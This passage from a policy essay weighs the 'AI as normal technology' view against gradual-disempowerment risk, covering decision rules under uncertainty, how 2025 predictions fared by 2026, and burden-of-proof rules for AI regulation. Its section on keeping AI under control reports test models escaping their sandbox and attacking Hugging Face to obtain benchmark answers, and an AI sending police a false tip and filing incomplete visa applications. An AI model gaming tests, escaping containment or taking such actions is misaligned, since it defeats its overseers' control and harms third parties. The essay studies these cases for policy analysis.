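where F is the capability of AI, S is the amount of safety knowledge, and e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Each extra unit of knowledge cuts the hazard by 63%. A later period of research has two advantages. Stronger models may make the research more productive, and what researchers learn has less time to go out of date. But development has to go ahead without that knowledge until then, and the research period itself may be more dangerous because the models are already more capable. If research is equally productive at any time and its results never go out of date, the best plan is to learn first.

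This raises a difficulty for Erdil's position, since a late pause needs advantages large enough to make up for the unprotected years before it. Better public understanding and better evidence could be among them. In 2023 a group of public figures called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and *Technology Speed Limits* describes the call as premature in hindsight. More powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm, and developers had learned a great deal by building them. This is reasonable evidence that a pause in 2023 would have prevented useful learning, but weaker evidence that continuing was the right decision at the time, since a risky choice can turn out well.

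Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants to stop now and negotiate afterwards. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responds to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. The pause is therefore partly reversible, but Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which a normal-technology author would count as a large loss.

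The debate was mainly about a rapid loss of control, and Erdil's argument is less convincing against a gradual one. It depends on people being at least as able to act later, once they understand the danger. If they understand it better but have less bargaining power, the delay may not help them. The delegation bill also needs less public education than a halt to AI research does, because most voters can already see why a benefits office should be able to function when its software fails.

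### Choosing without a probability

All of these calculations use probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable to guide policy on AI catastrophe. A government that agrees with them still has to choose a policy, and it can look for one that does reasonably well whether or not the risk is real.

The table uses the earlier figures of L = 50, K = 1, e = 0.5 and H = 5 for a strict rule. It adds a lighter measure, such as keeping some teams that work without AI. The lighter measure also costs 1, prevents 40% of the loss and does no other harm.

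| Policy | Result if the risk is real | Result if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −50 | 0 |
| Lighter measure | −31 | −1 |
| Strict rule | −26 | −6 |

The lighter measure has the best expected result for any probability between 5% and 50%, so two people who put the risk at 8% and 40% could both support it without either having to persuade the other. A policy is robust in this sense if it remains the best choice across a range of risk estimates, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want from resilience.

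The result depends heavily on how well the lighter measure works. If it averted only a tenth of the loss, it would never be the best choice, because doing nothing would be better below 20% and the strict rule would be better above it. Normal-technology authors who offer resilience as an alternative to restriction therefore need evidence that it would work against slow harm as well as cyberattacks. Structural theorists need evidence that the strict rule would do much better than the lighter measure.

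A more cautious government could compare only the worst result of each option and choose the least bad. Decision theorists call this maximin. Here it selects the strict rule, because −26 is better than −31 or −50. But maximin ignores everything except the worst case, so it would still select the strict rule if H were 24 instead of 5, however remote the danger seemed. Someone could also manipulate it by inventing a worse catastrophe.

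Another decision rule, minimax regret, is to compare each policy with the best choice for the same circumstances and pick the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Doing nothing could be worse by 24, the strict rule by 6, and the lighter measure by 5, so a government following minimax regret would pick the lighter measure. A government that does without probabilities may therefore still have to choose between decision rules that lead to different policies.

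Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle applies maximin only under conditions adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, the alternatives must have outcomes that people could hardly accept, and people must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, to exclude invented catastrophes. Deciding which threats are realistic still requires some judgement of likelihood.

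A ban on all advanced AI would be hard to justify under the condition about gains, because many people care a great deal about new medicines and higher incomes. The delegation bill comes much closer to meeting that condition. The agencies would give up some speed and savings, but most claimants could probably accept slightly slower decisions in return for keeping staff who know how to make them.

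## How each side's expectations have fared since 2025

People who ask the other side for stronger evidence should be able to say what would change their own minds. Narayanan and Kapoor tried to do this in their April 2025 essay by including predictions meant to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They made more predictions in their later guide and in the joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters.

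| Made in | By | Expectation | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events | No date |
| April 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Nor will it do so at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest" | No date |
| April 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks" | No date |
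| September 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor | The world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025" | 2027 |
| November 2025 | Both camps | "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science" | Early 2029 |
| November 2025 | Both camps | "humans are still basically employed to do most things" | Early 2029 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | Median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively | Those years |

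Both camps share the predictions for 2029, which they hedged with "probably". In July 2025, three of the people behind the joint statement attended a two-day workshop meant to identify strong near-term disagreements. They explain in Asterisk that, to everyone's surprise, the participants found none.

A quiet couple of years is weak evidence for either camp. Suppose one camp puts the chance that most people will still have jobs at the end of 2026 at 95%, and the other puts it at 90%. If most people do still have jobs then, someone who began undecided should raise their confidence in the first camp's view from 50% to only about 51%. Forecasting and persuasion are better tests, because the two camps disagreed about them in advance.

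### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction about forecasting on irreducible error, the randomness in events that no forecaster can remove. They think good human teams are already close to that limit. Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, objected that evolution had no particular reason to produce the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that training, data and tools, rather than biology, limit human forecasting. They contrasted forecasting with chess, where enormous amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage.

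In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). However, the contest mostly pits individuals against each other, and the prediction was mainly about teams. The Cup also rewards people for answering a lot of questions, which is easier for a bot. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Answering more questions can't fully explain the summer result, though, since the winning bot also beat the people who answered nearly everything.

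A closer test of the prediction is Metaculus's regular match between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every bot individually.

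Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the 0.26-point gap, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The apparent tie is therefore compatible with anything from a human lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6.

Other evidence also points to rough equality. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now considers the two close, though he has been working with a company that builds AI forecasters.

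The main dissent comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* says that AI hasn't equalled its superforecasters in work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. It describes a question about the US Federal Reserve on which they correctly kept their forecast steady, and argues that an AI system anchored to market prices would have moved with the market. It also says that Metaculus's professional forecasters have led "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition, which was true of some earlier rounds but not of the two in 2026.

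The prediction has held as worded, because AI hasn't meaningfully outperformed a trained team. But a 20-point human lead almost disappeared within about a year, probably faster than a reader of the original essay would have expected.

If human teams really are close to the limit, the bots should now level off at about the same score rather than overtake them. An Economist article, reprinted in Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), says the key question is whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can pass. If Metaculus runs three rounds a year, each as noisy as the last one, a true bot lead of 6 points would probably become clear within a year, but a lead of 3 points would take about four years.

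Even then, the two camps could disagree about whether the lead was meaningful, because Narayanan and Kapoor never specified how large it had to be. They also allow the human team "simple automated tools". If those tools came to include AI forecasters, the humans could match the bots by copying them, and the prediction would be almost impossible to refute.

The questions in these contests also differ from the ones a parliament would ask. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A question like "What will happen to appeals if parliament passes the delegation bill?" is conditional, which makes it harder to score because only one of the two futures will occur.

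### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less damaging to Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction than it first appears. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds by text. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved listeners by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved listeners by 4.6 points more. None of the human persuaders in the two main experiments had a higher estimated effect than AI.

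In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more.

Donating 21p is only slightly against anyone's interest. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. They made this objection more than a year before Hackenburg and colleagues published, so they didn't invent it to explain away the new result. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe their donation as low-stakes, and the effect had disappeared when they offered people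 a new bonus about four and a half months later. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether AI could persuade somebody to hand over their savings or sabotage their employer.

The results do count against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor named persuasion as an area where people already performed near the limit, and they said the speed of human thought doesn't matter in most areas. In these experiments AI sent about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how it worked. Most of AI's advantage apparently came from speed. Although that fits the view that AI is no wiser at persuading than a person, a voter in a text conversation would still face AI at full speed.

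Researchers may never test the prediction directly, because no ethics board is likely to approve an experiment in talking people into seriously harming themselves. The evidence would have to come from fraud cases and other incidents, which are much harder to compare with human attempts at persuasion.

The study's findings are more useful to structural theorists than the prediction it failed to test. Listeners mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies controlling the best models could decide which positions those models will argue for. People could plausibly lose political influence this way without anyone acting against their own interest. But among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. It is still unclear whether the effects of repeated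 conversations would add up.

### Scientific discovery

The prediction that AI wouldn't independently discover new science by early 2029 has fared badly. In May 2026, six months after the joint statement, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

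The signatories didn't exempt mathematics from their prediction, and it seems unlikely that many of them had results like these in mind when they wrote that the world of 2029 would look basically like today's. Someone could still defend the prediction by reading it narrowly, since mathematics isn't an experimental science and people chose these problems. "Independently" is also open to dispute in the second case. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

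Both camps signed the statement, so the mistake doesn't favour either. It was slightly smaller for the *AI 2027* forecasters, who said they agreed with this part "only barely". The mistake is some evidence that even people who expect rapid progress can underestimate it.

Narayanan offered an explanation in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, after the first result and before the second. He said AI was much better at tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and called Erdős problems a narrow domain. He thought AI was nowhere near the creativity needed to find surprising connections between unrelated fields. The explanation is reasonable, and the 2025 essay had already warned that easily measured tasks reveal little about professional work. It would be more convincing if he also used it to predict something that hadn't happened yet, such as much slower AI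 progress in sciences that depend on long experiments than in mathematics.

### Research on AI itself

AI research matters more to this dispute than mathematics because recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, could speed up everything else. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to it. In the joint statement, both camps expected that automating parts of AI research before strong AGI would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", because other parts would become bottlenecks.

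Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for those bottlenecks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an AI agent the central question, six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' own authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

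The agents started with ideas much like the original authors'. They tested these on small or artificial datasets, abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out problems that human reviewers later raised too, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A rerun of one project with a different model and software had much the same problems.

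This is a small study, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already taken a public position on the question, were on the research team. But Epoch AI (2026) found something similar in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, when it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. A computer could measure that gain, so the models didn't fall short simply because nobody could check their answers.

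Evidence from inside a leading company points the other way. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

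These findings are compatible, because an agent that can't choose a good research question can still save a great deal of time for someone who can. In his keynote, Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the engineer would work 1.5 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of the work. If AI research is at all similar, METR's estimate suggests that AI is helping with more than coding, or that coding is more than a third of the job.

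The joint statement predicted acceleration short of a dramatic change, and whether a doubling counts as dramatic is debatable. A doubling is far less than the explosive loop in *AI 2027*, but it makes Narayanan and Kapoor's "nowhere close" look too confident. Narayanan's position had moved by July 2026, when he told his audience to take recursive self-improvement seriously and said companies could achieve it in the lab. He still expected it to have little immediate effect on jobs.

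The *AI 2027* forecasters have revised their views too. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland and Larsen's was 2031. By November 2025 all three had moved their medians two to four years later. By November 2026 Kokotajlo thought AI would more likely than not fully automate AI research in 2027. That is a different milestone, but it suggests his timeline had shortened. Forecasts that move this much in both directions are a weak basis for a policy that depends on a particular year.

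### Keeping AI under control

The guide says controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark escaped from the test system and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as the first publicly known attack of its kind that an autonomous AI system designed and carried out. If a leading developer can't reliably contain its models during a test, the guide's claim is too optimistic.

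The incident happened in testing, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about organisations that use AI. They could also point out that such failures are visible and that companies respond to them. Anthropic later reported that Claude had sent police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. The company then began disconnecting its internal tests from the live internet, according to a news summary in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Normal-technology authors expect this kind of correction, although it came after the applications had been submitted.

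The joint statement did better than the guide on this subject. Both camps expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests would miss, and concluded that nobody should give them enough power to cause a catastrophe.

### Reliability, adoption and jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations about the economy have held up best. Their essay described a gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably. Narayanan's team has since measured reliability on two benchmarks, using models that three leading companies released over about two years. They checked how consistently an agent performed, whether small changes in its surroundings disrupted its performance, whether it detected its own failures, and how much damage those failures did. In the keynote, he reported that accuracy had risen dramatically while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

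An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing any given task. An office could safely use the first agent for the tasks it always gets right. The second would get through ten tasks in a row only about 3% of the time. Benchmarks usually give both agents the same score, which may help explain why businesses find AI less useful than its test results suggest.

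Software is a good place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI agents quickly. In October 2026 AI Forecast Ledger summarised a study finding that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. In August the same site had logged a report that Meta had abandoned a plan to become "AI-native" that would have cut some teams by 60%. According to the report, Meta's agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions".

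Employment figures are more mixed. US national totals still looked healthy in May 2026. Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that AI would replace radiologists within five years, but Narayanan says there are now more of them. However, according to an August headline in AI Forecast Ledger, a Stanford study found that entry-level employment had fallen by 19% in fields affected by AI. Narayanan argues that companies blame AI for layoffs that have financial causes. He and his colleagues found financial pressure in every case they examined. That doesn't rule out AI as a contributing cause, and financial pressure wouldn't explain why the losses were concentrated among beginners.

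Even evidence from a single occupation can be hard to interpret. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses from AI. In July 2026, Narayanan used translators as an example of stable employment. The two statements may refer to different groups, such as freelancers and salaried staff, but they show how easily someone could pick a figure to suit either view.

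Even a small fall in entry-level jobs would also matter to structural theorists. An economy can do well for years with fewer trainees, but it will eventually have fewer experienced people who could take work back from AI. The benefits office that stops training assessors raises the same worry at a single employer.

So far, the evidence fits slow diffusion better than a sudden transformation. It is too early to tell whether diffusion will take decades, because less than two years have passed since "AI as Normal Technology" appeared. The evidence also doesn't count for much against gradual disempowerment, which most structural theorists would expect to begin with slow diffusion.

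### What would count against the normal-technology view

A critic might reasonably ask what evidence Narayanan and Kapoor would accept against their thesis. They describe its core as "almost tautological" to the many readers who already share it, and they wrote in September 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. Stephen Casper, a co-author of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied in 2026 that what is left of the thesis is a truism. The word "normal" makes evidence against the thesis even harder to find because, as Thompson's list of normal upheavals showed, a great deal could go wrong without anyone having to give up the label.

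"AI as Normal Technology" is about the steps between a capability and its effects on society, so its proponents can fairly argue that it shouldn't be judged by each new breakthrough. They applied the same rule to disappointments in their response to GPT-5. But if AI keeps becoming more capable and the later steps keep getting shorter, the theory should eventually lose credibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor have named some conditions under which they would be wrong, and have committed to more than many authors in this debate. The clearest condition, from the joint statement, is that strong AGI is in use within a decade. They have also said that recursive self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

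But both conditions are hard to apply. The guide argues that people may not know whether "AGI" has been built even after the event. The joint statement defines strong AGI more strictly, but people could still argue for years about whether a system can do "virtually everything" that humans can. Recursive self-improvement is vaguer still. Narayanan said in the keynote that it could mean anything from an automated search for better settings to replacing the worldwide community of AI researchers. A company could announce that it had achieved the first while people still disagreed about whether it had achieved the second.

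Timing is a bigger problem for policy, because if strong AGI is the test, a government will learn that the normal-technology view was wrong only once strong AGI is in use. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this with their plan for an early warning system, which would detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform a field. They say that reaching that point would put much more pressure on their claims about slow adoption.

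Narayanan said in July 2026 that the slowest stage, in which organisations restructure themselves around AI, takes decades and had "not really started yet", even in software engineering. Software may provide the first test of this claim. If most software companies had completely reorganised by 2030, the claim would be wrong, and his expectations for hospitals and government agencies would look doubtful too. If they were still reviewing code much as they do now, he would deserve considerable credit.

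### Whether structural theorists have made predictions

The structural side has made fewer testable predictions. Kulveit and colleagues' main claims are conditional and undated. They describe what would happen to human influence if AI could replace people more cheaply, and they propose indicators to watch, but their argument doesn't imply how far any indicator should have moved by 2026. Korinek and Suh's dates for full automation are modeling assumptions taken from Hinton, whose forecast about radiologists is a reason to treat the dates cautiously.

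A theory can be useful without giving dates. Someone can predict that a neglected dam will fail in the next big flood without saying when that flood will come. But the prediction can't be tested if every flood the dam survives is then judged not to have been big enough. The structural argument could become untestable in a similar way, since its supporters can treat rising wages as hiding a loss of influence and falling wages as confirming it.

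Meta, one of the richest technology companies, tried to replace people with agents and stopped, which is awkward for the claim that competition rewards firms that do this. A structural theorist would answer that Meta's agents weren't good enough yet, so the condition hadn't been met. That is probably right. But the theorist could give the same answer after every failed attempt, unless they said in advance how good an agent has to be.

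Predicting social effects is also unusually difficult. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say he got the direction of the social effects wrong overall, and he has conceded that he did. This difficulty gives structural theorists some excuse for avoiding dates, but they can't avoid it altogether, because they are asking governments to act on claims about social effects.

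Structural-risk theorists could begin with narrow predictions in fields where AI already does much of the work. If human review is now the bottleneck in software, their theory implies that companies will come under pressure to review less. They could predict that, by the end of 2028, the leading software companies will release most of their new code without anyone reading it, and that companies that insist on reading it will have lost customers. If the leading companies still read most of their code by then and were doing just as well, the premise about competition would be weaker, at least for software.

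## Rules that assign the burden of proof in AI policy

A parliament voting on the delegation bill needs a rule about who must show what, because it can't wait until 2028 to find out whether software companies have stopped reading their own code. Governments, companies and researchers have used or proposed four main kinds of rule.

| Rule | Who must show what | What happens until they do |
|---|---|---|
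| Harm first | Regulators or victims must show that AI has caused damage | Developers and agencies carry on |
| Safety first | Developers must show that the risk is acceptable | They may not build or release the system |
| Agreed triggers | Whoever monitors a threshold must show whether AI has crossed it | Existing measures stay as they are |
| Evidence-seeking duties | Developers must supply information, but nobody has to prove harm or safety | Developers carry on, provided they report |

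### Harm first

Under a harm-first rule, regulators act only on demonstrated damage. Casper and colleagues quote several statements that lean toward this rule. The investor Martin Casado, for instance, wrote that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Few people apply the rule strictly. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill in 2024, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a milder law that mainly requires developers to disclose information.

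A harm-first rule works well when a harm is visible, limited and easy to trace, for example when an AI system wrongly refuses benefit claims and the claimants appeal. The rule also rarely restricts anything harmless.

Liability works badly for a slow harm with no single culprit, partly because courts usually ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a harm is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, every defendant can truthfully say that it would have happened anyway.

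Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman with tumours sued several makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She couldn't tell which company had made her mother's pills, so the Supreme Court of California allowed her to claim from the main manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A legislature could spread the cost of a slow harm across AI developers in the same way. But a citizen whose vote has gradually come to matter less would have nothing to show a court comparable to the woman's injury, which doctors could diagnose and link to the drug.

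### Safety first

A company must show a regulator that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar rule for advanced AI. Regulators would choose categories of risk and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to make the case that their activities stayed below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits were 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power or an unexpected economic shock.

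Concentration of power and economic shock come closest to what structural theorists fear, but it is hard to see how a developer could meet the burden of proof for either. The evidence that Wasil and colleagues discuss covers a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and the developer's security, safety culture and emergency planning. It could help to show that a model won't assist a terrorist, but it reveals very little about whether people will keep their influence over the state. Wasil and colleagues also define both risks as outcomes that happen when society hasn't adequately prepared or taken precautions, so a developer would have to vouch for what governments will do.

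Nuclear regulation, one of their models, shows why the problem is more than a shortage of data. An American reactor design must be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. A country with 50 such reactors should therefore expect core damage less than once in 200 years, so its regulator can control the national risk by setting a standard for each reactor.

A slow loss of influence doesn't add up in this way. Suppose ten developers each supply AI to a tenth of a country's agencies, and the state can't regain control of its decisions once more than half of the agencies depend on AI. If one developer withdrew, its customers would switch to the other nine, so each developer could show that its product added almost no risk, but not that the country was safe. A rule about added risk would allow all ten products, while a rule about total risk would block them all, however careful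 any one developer was.

A safety-first rule for this risk would in practice be a ban, because no single developer could prove that society will keep its influence. Developers also couldn't gather the evidence required. A manufacturer can support a claim of less than 1 failure in 1,000 with about 3,000 trials and no failures, but nobody can run 3,000 trials of a country. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism that risk probabilities are too unreliable to justify restrictions also applies to using them to lift restrictions.

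The rule becomes much more workable if the burden falls on the agency and the claim it must prove is smaller. A benefits office could show that its staff can still take over decisions from its AI system, perhaps by switching the system off for two weeks. Someone would also have to check the whole country, because every office might be relying on hiring the same few assessors in an emergency, and a national auditor would be better suited to that than any office or developer.

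Existing laws mostly do not require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Anthropic (2026) notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but a developer can do this without persuading anyone that its model is safe. California's law also limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which excludes harm that builds up without an incident.

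The European Union's AI Act comes closer in the case of the benefits office. It classes software that helps authorities decide who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk. Before putting such software on the market, the provider must assess whether it meets requirements that include human oversight. The provider usually does this assessment itself. Even if the software met every requirement, the office could have nobody ten years later who could do the work without it.

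Among companies, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends something very like affirmative safety. Developers would make a "strong argument" that their systems won't, for example, carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Ideally, third parties would decide which developers had to make such arguments and whether the arguments were good enough. But these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

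Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It changed the policy, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic used this structural argument to reduce its own burden of proof. A structural theorist could reasonably cite the change as evidence that competition erodes voluntary restraint. Anthropic keeps the stricter promise in one situation. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

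### Triggers agreed in advance

People who disagree about the future can sometimes agree on what to do if a particular event occurs. Someone who doubts that AI will ever greatly speed up AI research loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does. The burden of proof then falls on whoever has to show that AI has sped up research enough for the rule to apply.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold of this kind, which can be met in two ways. The company's models might become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the pace of AI progress might double for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such pace it has seen over at least three generations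 of models. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms normally multiplied models' effective scale by 9 each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so a forecast can be enough to meet its threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company first warned investors in October 2026 that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

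Structural theorists can cite this as a case where a company accepted an expectation as sufficient grounds for action. Acting on an expectation makes sense because benchmarks can show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that produced it, so a rule based on observation alone would always apply late. A normal-technology author could answer that outsiders can't check the forecast. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the expected amount of acceleration.

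The measures that follow are also fairly light, and none requires a pause. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and regular reports that outsiders review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that at this threshold the company commits to pursuing goals that it also describes as "no hard commitments". A company can reasonably act on a forecast when the measures are this light, but the precedent gives less support to a government that wants to halt development on the same basis.

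Triggers can also be harder to apply in practice than they seem. In its February post, Anthropic admitted that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

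The threshold for AI research has the same difficulty. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below the required 2. If that estimate had a standard error of 10%, there would be about a 44% chance that the true figure was 2 or more. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models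 hadn't crossed the threshold.

#### Who controls the evidence

METR had much better access to Anthropic's data than the public did. In its wider assessment of the company's acceleration, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

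Anthropic's reason may be good, because publishing the evidence could intensify the competition that structural theorists worry about. But the same competition gives every developer a reason to withhold evidence of how fast it is moving. The developer being assessed decides how much the public can see. It also wrote the threshold, decides whether it has met that threshold, and can change the policy.

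External review reduces this problem. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see a version of the risk report with only legally necessary redactions, and they can publish their disagreements. Anthropic selects them, with the approval of the trust that elects most of its board. The policy requires external review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the research threshold. Anthropic says that it has met the threshold as a company but that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hasn't, so it is unclear when the requirement takes effect. A regulator with legal access to the unredacted evidence would avoid this difficulty. Drug regulators routinely see trade secrets that competitors don't.

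#### A trigger for slow harm

The thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research, so none of them would detect gradual disempowerment. For example, obedient AI systems could replace most of a country's officials without crossing any threshold.

A parliament could write its own trigger into the delegation law. Suppose the law required a benefits office to start rebuilding its staff once it could do only 60% of its normal work without AI. The office managed 80% last year and 70% this year, and new assessors take two years to train. If its capacity kept falling at that rate and it waited until 60% to start hiring, it would be down to 40% by the time the new assessors were ready. To stop the decline at 60%, it would have had to start hiring last year, at 80%, when a single test could not yet show a trend.

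This makes the words "or expect" useful for slow harms. It also shows their drawback, since an office that hired on the basis of one test would sometimes be reacting to two bad weeks. That drawback is acceptable because a false alarm would, at worst, leave the office with a few more trained assessors than it needs. But the agency's managers shouldn't make the forecast, because they would have to find the money for the extra staff.

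### Evidence-seeking duties

Governments can also pass rules mainly to learn more about AI. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

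Their 15 goals are all of this second kind:

- A government institute would research AI risks and evaluate systems.
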